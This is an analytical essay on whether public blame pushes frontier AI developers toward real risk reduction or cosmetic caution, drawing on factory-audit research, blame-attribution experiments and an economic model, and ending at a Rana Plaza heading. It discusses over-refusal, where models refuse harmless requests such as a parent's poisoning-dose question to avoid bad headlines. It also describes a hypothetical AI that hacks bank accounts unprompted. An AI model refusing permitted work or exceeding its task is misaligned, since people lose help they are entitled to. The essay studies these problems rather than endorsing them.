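# Does reputational blame on frontier AI developers produce real safety work or cosmetic caution?

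## The question, and how to tell real safety work from appearances

Reputational accountability is the pressure that public blame puts on a company, which may lose customers, staff, investors or political goodwill as a result. Legal penalties are separate, though the two often occur together. The toy industry came under this pressure in the mid-1990s, after two serious factory fires in China and Thailand. An international campaign demanded that toy companies take more responsibility for workers at their suppliers, and in 1995 the industry's main trade association adopted its first code of conduct. According to *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014), campaigners kept reporting child labour, excessive overtime and violations of trade union rights, which eventually led the industry to set up a factory inspection programme in 2004. By 2009, about half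 of China's 3,500 to 4,000 toy factories had joined it.

Public blame produced a code and later an inspection programme. Someone would still have to check whether workers in those factories became less likely to die in a fire or began to take home the legal wage.

The same uncertainty applies to the companies that build AI. When an AI system causes harm, the public tends to blame the company that built the underlying model, even if another company deployed it or a user misused it. That company is often a frontier developer, one of the few that build the most capable general-purpose models. Blame may lead the developer to make substantive risk reductions, which make the harm less likely or less severe. Or it may lead to cosmetic caution, which lowers the chance of bad publicity but leaves the risk about the same. Which of the two does blame lead to, and under what conditions?

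Caution can be cosmetic without being dishonest, because a developer's staff can sincerely believe in a measure that does nothing for safety. The term "safety-washing", which critics of AI companies sometimes use by analogy with greenwashing, misses such cases because it implies that a company is misleading people. A plausible example is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Refusing a schoolchild's chemistry question spares the developer an embarrassing headline, and the engineers who trained the model to refuse may well think they have made the world safer.

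### Developers, deployers and users

An AI product usually depends on several companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip makers and cloud companies sit far upstream. The part of the chain between the model and its user matters most for questions of blame. The upstream developer makes the model. The deployer builds it into a product or service, such as a shopping assistant or a coding tool. The user gives that product a request or a task. European law similarly distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", and does not count a person who uses an AI system privately as a deployer. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction in *Whose Risks Count?*, their study of 9,001 recorded AI incidents.

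These are roles, and one company can hold several. OpenAI is a research lab, a seller of models and the operator of its own chatbot, as Cen and colleagues point out. This affects both how fair blame is and what it is likely to achieve. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, controlled both the model and the product. If someone uses a model to commit fraud through another company's app, headlines may still name the developer, but it has quite different options for preventing a repeat.

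### Decoupling

Sociologists who study organisations call the gap between an organisation's official policies and its daily practice decoupling. Egels-Zandén traces the idea to John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that an organisation facing incompatible demands can meet some through its policies and others through its practice. Factories that supply well-known companies face such demands, because their buyers want goods quickly and cheaply but also want legal wages and limited overtime. A factory that signs a buyer's code of conduct and ignores it can keep the contract and meet the deadline, as long as nobody checks closely.

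The buyer is typically a brand, a well-known company that buys from factories it does not own and is blamed for conditions in them. Brands check these factories through supplier audits, which are inspections against the buyer's code of conduct, usually by a private firm. For *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (2017), LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne interviewed auditors and their clients. They found that the brand decides when and where the auditor looks, and how far down the supply chain. The auditor cannot make an owner open a locked door, and the results stay confidential to the client.

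Meyer and Rowan described policy–practice decoupling, the form in which an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. Egels-Zandén's study of toy factories gives an example. In 2004 local interviewers approached workers outside the gates, unannounced, and asked about eight rules that appeared both in Swedish retailers' codes and in Chinese labour law. The retailers had chosen the factories as the best in their class. Of the four that the study later revisited, three paid less than the legal minimum wage, then about €40 a month. Three told workers what to say to auditors and paid them for the right answers. Factories also hid part of the workforce during audits and forged time cards.

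By 2009 the same four factories followed most of the rules, so a gap of this kind can close. All four still broke the limit on working hours in peak season, two still failed to provide the required insurance, and some workers put on protective equipment only when an auditor was due. The four factories were picked for their good record, so they can't represent an industry. Still, the researchers asked the same questions in the same places five years apart without relying on the companies' own audit files, which research on this subject had rarely done.

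Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this familiar picture obscures another form of decoupling, which they consider more prevalent and more consequential. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation does what it promised, but the promised activity doesn't produce the intended result. One of LeBaron and colleagues' interviewees described a factory where one audit required the fire extinguisher to hang 36 inches from the ground and another required 32. The factory was advised to put up two hooks and move the extinguisher between them. LeBaron and colleagues present this as an example of suppliers learning to beat the system, but it also shows that a factory can follow a rule exactly without reducing the danger of fire.

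Brands, like factories, can do this. *Organizing Means–Ends Decoupling* (Stål and Corvellec, 2022) treats used-garment collection by Swedish fast-fashion retailers as an example. The shops do take back old clothes, but it is doubtful what this achieves. *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the same explanation for why private codes and audits have not brought lasting improvement in labour conditions. Brands carry out their programmes without producing the intended outcomes for workers.

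Activities that don't work can persist partly because nobody can tell that they don't work. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what organisations actually do, trace causes to effects, and measure results. To prevent cheating, people who write standards for such a field set concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them, which secures compliance. But rigid rules are poorly suited to problems that have many interacting causes and vary from site to site, and they leave people on site little room for judgment. Wijen concludes that making organisations follow their policies more closely can therefore leave their practices further from achieving the intended results.

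Wijen was writing about sustainability labels, such as those for timber and fish, but the description seems to fit AI safety at least as well. Much of the work happens inside a few companies, researchers dispute which methods reduce which risks, and the worst potential harms have not yet occurred. If so, the symptoms that Bromley and Powell list are worth watching for in AI companies: increasingly complex internal structures, endless reform, and resources that drift away from the core goal. To outsiders, all three could look like signs that a company takes safety seriously.

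### Five tests

Outsiders can see some safety work, such as a model's refusals or a published policy, but not other work, such as internal monitoring or security against theft of the model. The first of five tests for any measure a company adopts after a scandal is whether outsiders can see it.

1. It operates where outsiders cannot see. Good publicity is then an unlikely motive.
2. It costs the company something, whether money, speed, sales or a feature that customers liked.
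3. Someone the company does not control can check it. For AI this will often be an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices.
4. It lasts after the news fades.
5. The harm itself falls.

Safety work is meant to reduce harm, but incident counts measure harm too poorly to replace the other tests. Allmendinger and colleagues drew their 9,001 incidents from public databases, which depend on media coverage and miss whatever goes unreported. A drop in recorded incidents after a scandal may mean that the product got safer or that journalists stopped covering it. Company disclosures add little. In the 1,901 cases that the researchers could match with securities filings, the company reported the incident less than 2% of the time. For catastrophes that have never happened, there is no baseline against which to measure a decline.

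Even when a company clearly improves safety, it can be hard to tell whether blame was the cause. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, after a judge approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case earlier that year. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Because these pressures were so mixed, it is difficult to say what bad publicity alone would have achieved.

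Cost is easier to observe, but it is a misleading sign of real safety work. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, reported that companies typically spend up to 80% of their ethical sourcing budget on auditing. LeBaron and colleagues, who cite the figure, conclude from two decades of evidence that audit programmes generally fail to detect or correct the problems they look for. A company can spend heavily on measures that don't work, particularly if the spending reassures people.

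Public measures can work, so a measure's visibility doesn't show that it is cosmetic. The best evidence comes from American mines. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law required public companies that own mines to include safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. The information was already on a regulator's website, so the law changed only who was likely to notice it. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes research comparing these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to meet this requirement. The additional reports led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Investors evidently paid attention, because mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order in a securities filing as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Productivity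 also fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies were paying for real changes at the mines.

Requiring the companies to publicly report injuries probably helped, because they could have met a requirement to publish safety policies just by writing better policies.

A second part of the same Act shows how a measure can look respectable and still fail. Since 2012 certain companies have had to report on their use of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, whose trade helps finance armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule was public, mandatory and long-lived, but *Conflict Minerals* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical evidence that it had reduced violence there. GAO attributes this partly to gold, which is harder to trace and easier to smuggle than the other minerals.

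The remaining tests also have weaknesses. A rule may be easy to check only because it is trivial, like one setting the height of a fire extinguisher. An empty ritual can continue for decades after the news coverage ends. The public cannot tell whether hidden work is excellent or nonexistent, so asking that a measure be out of public view conflicts with asking that someone verify it. A company can reduce this conflict by letting an outside evaluator inspect the hidden work. Confidence in a measure should therefore grow with the number of tests it passes, and grow most when one of them is a measured fall in harm.

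### Where the comparison with factories holds, and where it breaks

Clothing, toy and electronics brands have faced public blame for three decades, much longer than AI developers. In both cases, the public blames the company whose name it recognises, even if a supplier ran the factory or another company ran the AI product. Both have also responded with written promises. Brands wrote codes of conduct, and AI developers publish safety frameworks, which say how they test models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. A typical framework describes levels of dangerous ability, such as help with making biological weapons, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. Unlike a brand's code, which mostly sets requirements for suppliers, a framework sets requirements for the developer that wrote it, and the developer can rewrite it.

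The larger difference is that a brand takes the blame for what happens while other people make its goods, whereas a developer takes the blame for what happens when other people use its product. The developer therefore has much more control over the product. It can retrain its model, restrict it or cut off a customer, while a brand can only press a factory owner to change or take its orders elsewhere.

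A developer can see less of how its model is used than a brand can see of conditions in a factory. The brand can send someone to the factory, even if the visit is stage-managed. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can read the requests that arrive, but may not know who sent them, what product they came through or what anyone did with the answers. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot see even the requests, and it cannot recall the model. Other companies in the chain may not supply the missing information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes knowledge of risks as siloed within each company, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and adds that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact.

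AI supply chains also differ in how failures can be repaired. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that they lack the modularity and spare capacity that let conventional supply chains find, isolate and correct a failure. A clothing brand can drop one bad factory and keep selling shirts, whereas a flaw in a widely used model may appear in every product built on it. However, repairing the model can also fix the flaw in many of those products at once.

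The two Dodd-Frank rules suggest how these differences might change the effect of blame. Mine owners had to disclose injuries at mines they ran themselves, and injuries fell. The companies that reported on conflict minerals were many steps removed from the armed groups, and the violence continued. GAO does not attribute the continued violence to that distance, and two cases prove little. But if control over the source of the harm explains the difference, an AI developer is in both positions. It is like the mine owner when its own chatbot abuses a student, and like the companies reporting on conflict minerals when a stranger commits fraud with its model through another company's product. Blame would then probably do more good in the chatbot case than in the fraud case, even if the headlines were equally bad.

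## How blame reaches the developer and which work it rewards

Before blame can make an AI model safer, people have to notice a harm, connect it with AI and hold the model's developer responsible. They then have to do something that hurts the developer's business or political standing. Finally, the developer has to conclude that safety work will protect it better than public relations. Researchers know much more about how people assign blame than about how much it harms companies or what companies do about it.

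### Blame for a supplier's wrongdoing

People readily blame a company for something its supplier did. *Chain liability in multitier supply chains* (Hartmann and Benoit, 2014) reports four experiments in which participants read short descriptions of environmental damage and judged how responsible the buying company was. Participants held it more responsible when the supplier's behaviour had caused the damage than when the cause was beyond anyone's control. They also blamed it more when a company rather than a single employee had made the decision, and when the damage was more severe. Those who held the company more responsible were angrier and more inclined to boycott it.

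Participants blamed the company as much for a distant supplier as for a close one. Blame also did not depend on the company's size or on whether it had an environmental management system, a set of procedures for monitoring and reducing its environmental impact. If people judge AI developers in the same way, a published safety framework will do little to protect a developer from blame once something has gone wrong. That would weaken the motive for both cosmetic measures and good procedures, but developers would still benefit from making accidents less severe.

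A later study suggests that consumers cannot tell which remedies work. Hartmann, Forkmann and colleagues (2022), in *A consumer perspective on managing the consequences of chain liability*, compared three responses to a supplier's misconduct: doing nothing, explaining each party's part in it, and taking substantive action. Consumers considered dropping the supplier, monitoring it and helping it improve about equally adequate. Combining several of these measures did more to restore consumers' willingness to buy, but their willingness remained lower than before the incident.

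These remedies have very different effects on the people who work in the factory or live near it. Dropping a supplier may leave conditions there unchanged, and LeBaron and colleagues found that audits, the usual form of monitoring, generally fail to correct the problems they are meant to detect. A brand that wants its customers back therefore has little reason to choose the most effective remedy over the cheapest.

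Both studies rely on what people say they would feel or do. Survey respondents don't have to follow through on a boycott they announce, so the real loss of sales is probably smaller. The studies also concern blame that passes from a supplier to its customer. A frontier developer is a customer of the firms that prepare its training data. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the software researcher David Gray Widder compares OpenAI, which disavowed responsibility for the pay and conditions of a subcontractor's data labellers, with Nike, which at first did the same about sweatshops. But when a chatbot or an agent causes harm, blame passes the other way, from a model's users to the company that supplied it.

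### Whom people blame when AI causes harm

Evidence on AI is thinner, and participants in the most relevant experiments do not choose between a developer and a separate deployer. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a fictional AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, but released it anyway to outpace competitors. Participants gave the user 88 points of blame out of 100, the developer 78 and the AI itself 49. In another version, the user only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and went grocery shopping. The AI chose to hack the accounts, and the developer had not tested it properly. Participants gave the developer 82 points, the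 AI 68 and the user 36.

Participants scored each party's blame separately, so blaming the developer did not require them to blame anyone else less. Yet the user received 36 points, compared with 50 in an earlier experiment that used much the same story without mentioning a developer. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two separate experiments. However, participants in the later experiment were also told that the user had left the AI unattended, which one would expect to increase the user's blame.

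In Carro and Lagnado's study, people blamed a negligent developer about equally whether it had ignored a warning or had never run the proper tests. Carro and Lagnado did not ask how people would judge a developer that tested thoroughly and still missed the problem, which is the most important comparison for a developer deciding how much to spend on safety. If people would blame that developer just as much, blame gives developers little reason to test.

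People also blame the AI itself, and some of that blame never reaches a company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as a fake kidnapping and the loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Some of this shift was automatic, because removing one party raises the others' percentages. After allowing for that, participants still shifted extra blame onto the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts.

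One participant judged a case about a leaked manuscript and at first assigned 40% of the fault to the company, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. With the AI excluded, the company's share fell to 30% and the victim's rose to 25%. Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one party because, they argue, two corporations can divide responsibility by contract. Their experiment therefore cannot show which of the two the public would blame.

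A company may gain by describing its model as having acted on its own. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that "autonomous decision-making" can become a defence. They also argue that companies could learn from public blame. Complaints that people don't know how a system works point to a lack of transparency, complaints that it overruled them point to a lack of human control, and complaints that the outcome was unethical point to a breach of shared norms. The article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a company that has used blame this way.

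Blaming one party need not mean blaming another less. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that people strongly blamed both the developers and the users of AI systems that make decisions about others. Blame of developers depended most on whether a decision was unfair, while blame of users depended most on whether it was harmful. Simple explanations of the system's decisions did not affect blame unless they were openly discriminatory, for example because they cited race or gender, in which case people blamed both developers and users more. A developer could therefore be blamed more for a system that reveals its reasons than for one that hides them, even if both discriminate equally.

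As AI systems do more by themselves, their users may attract less of the blame. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) found that participants blamed human drivers and soldiers more than people who left the same work to self-driving cars or robot soldiers. The less involved the humans were, the more participants shifted blame to others.

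Outside the laboratory, companies do not always respond when it is clear who is responsible. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports. The developer was also the deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a recorded response. Companies that answered journalists or regulators often blamed someone else. For example, when a sepsis prediction model made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Only five of the recorded responses were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none described what the company would do differently.

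Richards and colleagues found no responses for large language models that other businesses had deployed. The database relies on news reports, so these proportions may not hold for AI incidents in general, but they are a reason not to assume that blame always reaches the developer, or that the developer responds when it does.

### Does blaming the developer relax deployers?

One objection to blaming the developer is that it lets off other companies in the AI supply chain. The objection draws on research into how these companies divide their work. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains in which each company may know little about others even one or two steps away. Providers sell access to their models with few if any checks on who the customers are or what they intend to do, and try to keep control while limiting their own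 legal risk.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who consistently acknowledged possible harms but usually considered dealing with them somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible.

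Neither study examines what deployers do when the public blames developers, so the objection goes beyond their evidence. A deployer that expects the headlines to name OpenAI or Anthropic has less to lose by skipping its own tests, and some harms that only the deployer could have prevented will then occur. Carro and Lagnado's experiment lends this some support, because people judged the user more leniently when they also heard about the developer's negligence. But that user was a private individual. The users in Lima and colleagues' research come closer to deployers, and people blamed them heavily alongside the developers.

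Some deployers also worry about their own reputations. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients told Widder and Nafus he feared that any failure "looks bad on us", and said the company was careful about whom it sold to. Hopkins and Klyman describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly redirect blame, but they add that companies also suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the supply chain. A deployer that expects to share the blame for its supplier's mistakes has good reason to keep testing.

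The main argument for blaming the developer anyway is that the developer can fix a fault once for everyone. If a model sometimes reveals personal data and the developer does not fix the problem, every deployer needs its own filter, and some will build a bad one or none.

This is persuasive for faults that are the same everywhere, but much less so for harms that depend on the setting. Information about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger a teenager, and perhaps only the deployer knows which of them is asking. A developer that takes the blame cannot easily tell them apart, so it will be tempted to make the model refuse both. Misplaced blame could therefore directly cause over-refusal.

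*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Regulators can at least try to do this. Hopkins and Klyman note that the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom, a telephone company, $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden. The public rarely has the information to make such distinctions, and people remember a familiar company name more easily than the structure of a supply chain.

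### What blame costs a developer

Bad publicity has not caused a mass departure of ChatGPT users. In October 2025, Tech.eu published "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman", and OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion. During those months, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over alleged harms to its users. The figures don't show whether the bad publicity slowed growth.

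People also keep using things they distrust. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, cites a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept climbing. Businesses do the same. The technical lead at the virtual-reality company told Widder and Nafus that he did not trust Facebook, which owned the headsets and platform his product needed. He compared relying on Facebook to building on sand, but the company kept using its platform.

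Customers may stay because leaving is expensive or because every alternative has the same faults. Consolidation may also make certain providers "too big to fail", according to Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, in its review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper.

Other losses are harder to measure. A scandal may lead a researcher to work elsewhere or a legislator to support a stricter law, even if the developer loses no subscribers. A few corporate customers may matter more than millions of people who use a free chatbot, and companies can ask awkward questions before they sign a contract. None of the studies above estimates these losses. A scandal may also hurt rivals, since companies in an industry partly share a reputation.

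### Danger as a selling point

Some critics suspect that warning about AI's dangers helps companies sell it. An AI that could threaten humanity is presumably powerful enough to be worth buying, and a company that warns of the threat also looks responsible. Anthropic is an obvious example, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly speaks about the risks of AI, and Gioino reports that the company's emphasis on safety has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'.

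Gioino argues that this emphasis nevertheless breeds distrust, and points to the airlines. By the 1930s their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am ignored the taboo in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Amodei instead attributes the distrust to the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases.

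The polls that Gioino cites cannot settle this, because they measure distrust but not its cause. Both claims may well be true of different audiences. A corporate buyer who hears that AI is dangerous, but that one supplier's is less so, has a reason to choose that supplier, while a member of the public may remember only the danger.

Selling safety can lead to real safety work if buyers check what they are buying. A bank that tests whether a model leaks confidential documents gives the developer a reason to prevent leaks. If the bank relies on the developer's image instead, the developer can win the sale by sounding careful.

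### Visible and hidden work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding measurable work may lead people to neglect work that is hard to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on everything else. Their employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. Public blame can similarly draw AI companies away from less visible safety work if it depends mostly on the work that outsiders see.

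A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows when this happens. A developer chooses an amount of visible effort, v, such as refusals, and an amount of hidden effort, h, such as internal monitoring. Together these cost

½v² + ½h² + cvh

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort cost more than the one before. In the last term, c measures how much the two kinds of work compete. If c is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive, perhaps because the same engineers do both.

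The developer gains m per unit of either kind of effort from its own motives, which might include conscience or the wish for a reliable product. Reputation adds pa per unit of visible effort and pb per unit of hidden effort, where p is the strength of public pressure, and a and b measure how much each kind of work improves the developer's reputation. The value of b can be above zero because poor security may lead to a break-in that outsiders see, and because employees and outside evaluators may talk about the work.

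The developer increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

v + ch = m + pa

h + cv = m + pb

Solving these two equations gives

v = [(pa + m) − c(pb + m)] / (1 − c²)

h = [(pb + m) − c(pa + m)] / (1 − c²)

Suppose that m = 1, c = 0.5 and a = 1, and that hidden work matters four times as much for safety as visible work, so that safety equals 0.2v + 0.8h. The results are as follows.

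| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public pressure (p = 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pressure, with little credit for hidden work (p = 1, b = 0.2) | 1.87 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Pressure, with more credit for hidden work (p = 1, b = 0.8) | 1.47 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

When hidden work earns little credit, pressure makes the developer work harder overall but makes its model less safe. The same pressure improves safety by about 70% when hidden work earns more credit. Pressure increases hidden effort only if the credit for hidden work (b) outweighs the added difficulty that more visible work creates for it (ca, which is 0.5 in this example).

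Safety starts to improve at a slightly lower value of b, about 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.5, hidden effort falls, but the increase in visible effort more than makes up for it. So even clear evidence that a scandal had reduced hidden effort would not prove that the scandal did harm.

Blame can reduce hidden work only if the two kinds of work compete, meaning c is positive. If c were negative, visible work would make hidden work easier, and blame would increase hidden work even if nobody gave the developer credit for it. This is plausible because a company that publishes a promise to test its models for dangerous abilities may have to build the tests, which it can then also use internally. Competition seems most likely in the weeks after a scandal, when a company has to respond with the staff it already has. Later it can hire, although experienced safety researchers may be hard to find.

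The example also assumes that blame doesn't change the developer's own motives. A scandal might strengthen them by showing the staff what their product can do to people, or weaken them if the staff come to see safety as public relations. The weights in the safety formula are also guesses. If visible and hidden work mattered equally, blame would improve safety in both cases in the table. The model can't be used to tell which of these situations an actual company is in. For that, one would need to know how much credit hidden work earns and how far visible work takes resources away from it.

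### When the right action looks bad

Blame can also do damage when resources aren't scarce. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki show how in *Bad Reputation* (2003), using the example of a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and the customer can't tell which. An honest mechanic does the repair the car needs, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done before, but not whether those cars needed them.

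Suppose an honest mechanic has, by chance, had to replace several engines in a row. One more might convince customers that he is a cheat, so when the next car needs an engine, he gives it a tune-up instead. Customers who understand this stop coming, since they can no longer expect the right repair. In the worst case, nobody hires even an honest mechanic, and the concern for reputation destroys all the value of the business. Ely and Välimäki also find that these losses can be avoided if the customers, like the mechanic, have long-term interests.

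A developer faces a similar problem whenever outsiders can see what its model did but not whether it was right. Suppose a child has just swallowed some tablets, and a parent asks a chatbot how many would be dangerous. A good answer may save the child, but in a screenshot it could look like advice on poisoning. Since a reckless developer's model would have answered too, a careful developer may train its model to refuse so that it doesn't look reckless.

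The same reasoning applies to disclosure. A careful company finds and publishes serious flaws, but readers may be unable to tell whether a flaw was found because the model is bad or because the testing is good. A larger safety budget would not solve this problem, but observers who know the circumstances might. An outside evaluator or a corporate customer with a long contract can judge better than people who know the company only from the news.

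### When people who must answer for a decision think harder

The economic models assume that a company sees its situation clearly and responds to incentives. Psychologists have studied whether pressure changes how people think. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability, or expecting to have to justify oneself to others, improves thinking only under rather special conditions. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their decision than in how it turned out.

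When these conditions are absent, people do what is easier. They tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and they look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves.

A public scandal meets few of the conditions. It comes after the decision, and the audience has already made its views clear and judges by the outcome, often without knowing much about the technology. Executives would therefore probably defend what they did and promise what critics demand, whether or not that would help. The responses that Richards and colleagues collected, with their references to third parties and customers' settings, seem largely to fit this pattern.

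However, engineers who watched a colleague explain a scandal to journalists know, before they release another model, that someone may question them about it. Whether this makes them more thoughtful or only more conformist depends partly on who they expect to question them. Much of the research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed concerns individuals in experiments, so the findings may not apply to companies with thousands of employees, where the person who makes a decision is often not the person who explains it.

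### Predictions

The history of factories, of hazardous industries and of AI companies can test the following predictions.

1. After a scandal, visible measures will come first. Hidden work will grow mainly where outsiders have some way of learning about it, such as an evaluator's report or a serious incident that the company cannot conceal. If it grows just as much where nobody could have found out, the company's own motives matter more than the multitask model suggests.

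2. Visible work will displace hidden work most when a company has to respond at once with its existing staff, and less when it has the time and money to hire.

3. Blame will lead to specific repairs when the harm occurs in a product that the developer runs itself. When the harm depends on circumstances that only a deployer or a user knows, blame will more often lead to broad refusals and restrictions.

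4. If blaming developers relaxes deployers, deployers will cut back their own checks, or fail to introduce any, after scandals in which the headlines name only the developer. Deployers that tighten their checks after such a scandal would be evidence against this.

5. Developers that publish embarrassing test results or incidents and suffer for it will publish less the next time, unless readers can compare them with equally candid competitors.

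6. Scrutiny will change decisions when a company expects it beforehand and it comes from people who understand the work. Outrage after the event will produce more justifications and promises.

7. In factories, shaming brands will have improved the conditions that a visitor can see or photograph, such as fire exits and protective equipment, more than those that are easy to hide, such as unpaid overtime or the dismissal of workers who try to form a union.

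## Labor scandals: did shaming brands change conditions in factories?

In the 1990s, campaigners publicised low pay and poor conditions at Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Between 1990 and 1996, the number of articles in major newspapers about sweatshops and child labour more than tripled. Nike and other large footwear companies signed codes of conduct. Signing a code takes little effort, so workers' pay is better evidence of change.

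### Indonesian wages

Pay in Indonesia was also rising because of US trade pressure. American groups complained in 1989 and 1992 that the country violated workers' rights, and the US government threatened to withdraw tariff privileges that covered nearly a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States. The Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms.

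To separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage, Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the regions or industries that activists had targeted. The minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, but activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. If, for example, pay rose by 50% at exporting shoe factories and by 35% at exporting furniture factories, the minimum wage might explain the 35% and the campaigns the remaining 15 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

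The comparison would mislead if pay in shoe factories would have risen faster anyway, for example because foreigners were buying more shoes. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the study, allowed for changes in output, productivity, technology and exchange rates, and the result held.

The 2010 article reports large real wage increases at the targeted plants, and the earlier versions suggest how large. In 2004 Harrison and Scorse estimated that the minimum wage had raised unskilled workers' real pay by 25% between 1990 and 1996, and that pay rose by a further 10 to 20% at exporting and foreign-owned plants in the targeted industries. In *Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005), the corresponding estimates were 35% and 20%.

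Harrison and Scorse changed their minds more about the harm the campaigns did. In 2004 they found that targeted plants were more likely to close, but that surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. A year later they called the campaigns a "win-win". But in their 2010 article, they reported that profits and investment fell and that smaller plants became more likely to close. Still, they never found that activism significantly reduced employment, whereas in both early versions they found that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by up to 10 percentage points. Growing demand for Indonesian clothes and shoes probably helped protect jobs, and the same campaign against a shrinking industry might have reduced employment.

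The 2004 paper uses a model of minimum-wage compliance that also helps to explain why bad publicity would raise pay. A factory gains by underpaying its workers if

(1 − μ)[π(w) − π(M)] > μF

Here μ is the chance that someone catches the factory, F is the penalty, π(w) is the profit at the factory's preferred wage, and π(M) is the profit at the required wage. As an invented example, suppose underpaying saves $100,000 and the penalty is $500,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the factory expects to gain $90,000 and lose $50,000, so it underpays. At 20%, it expects to gain $80,000 and lose $100,000, so it pays the required wage. Indonesian inspectors evidently posed little threat, because by 1999 the average wage for production workers was above the legal minimum at only about half of all plants. Campaigners made detection more likely, and losing an order from Nike could cost a factory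 far more than a fine.

These wage gains count against the prediction that shaming mostly improves what a visitor can see. A visitor can't see a wage, but workers know what they earn and can tell an organiser, so low pay may be easier to expose than, say, a weak wall. It is less clear whether the gains lasted, because the data behind the early estimates stop in 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis.

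### Rana Plaza, the Accord and the Alliance

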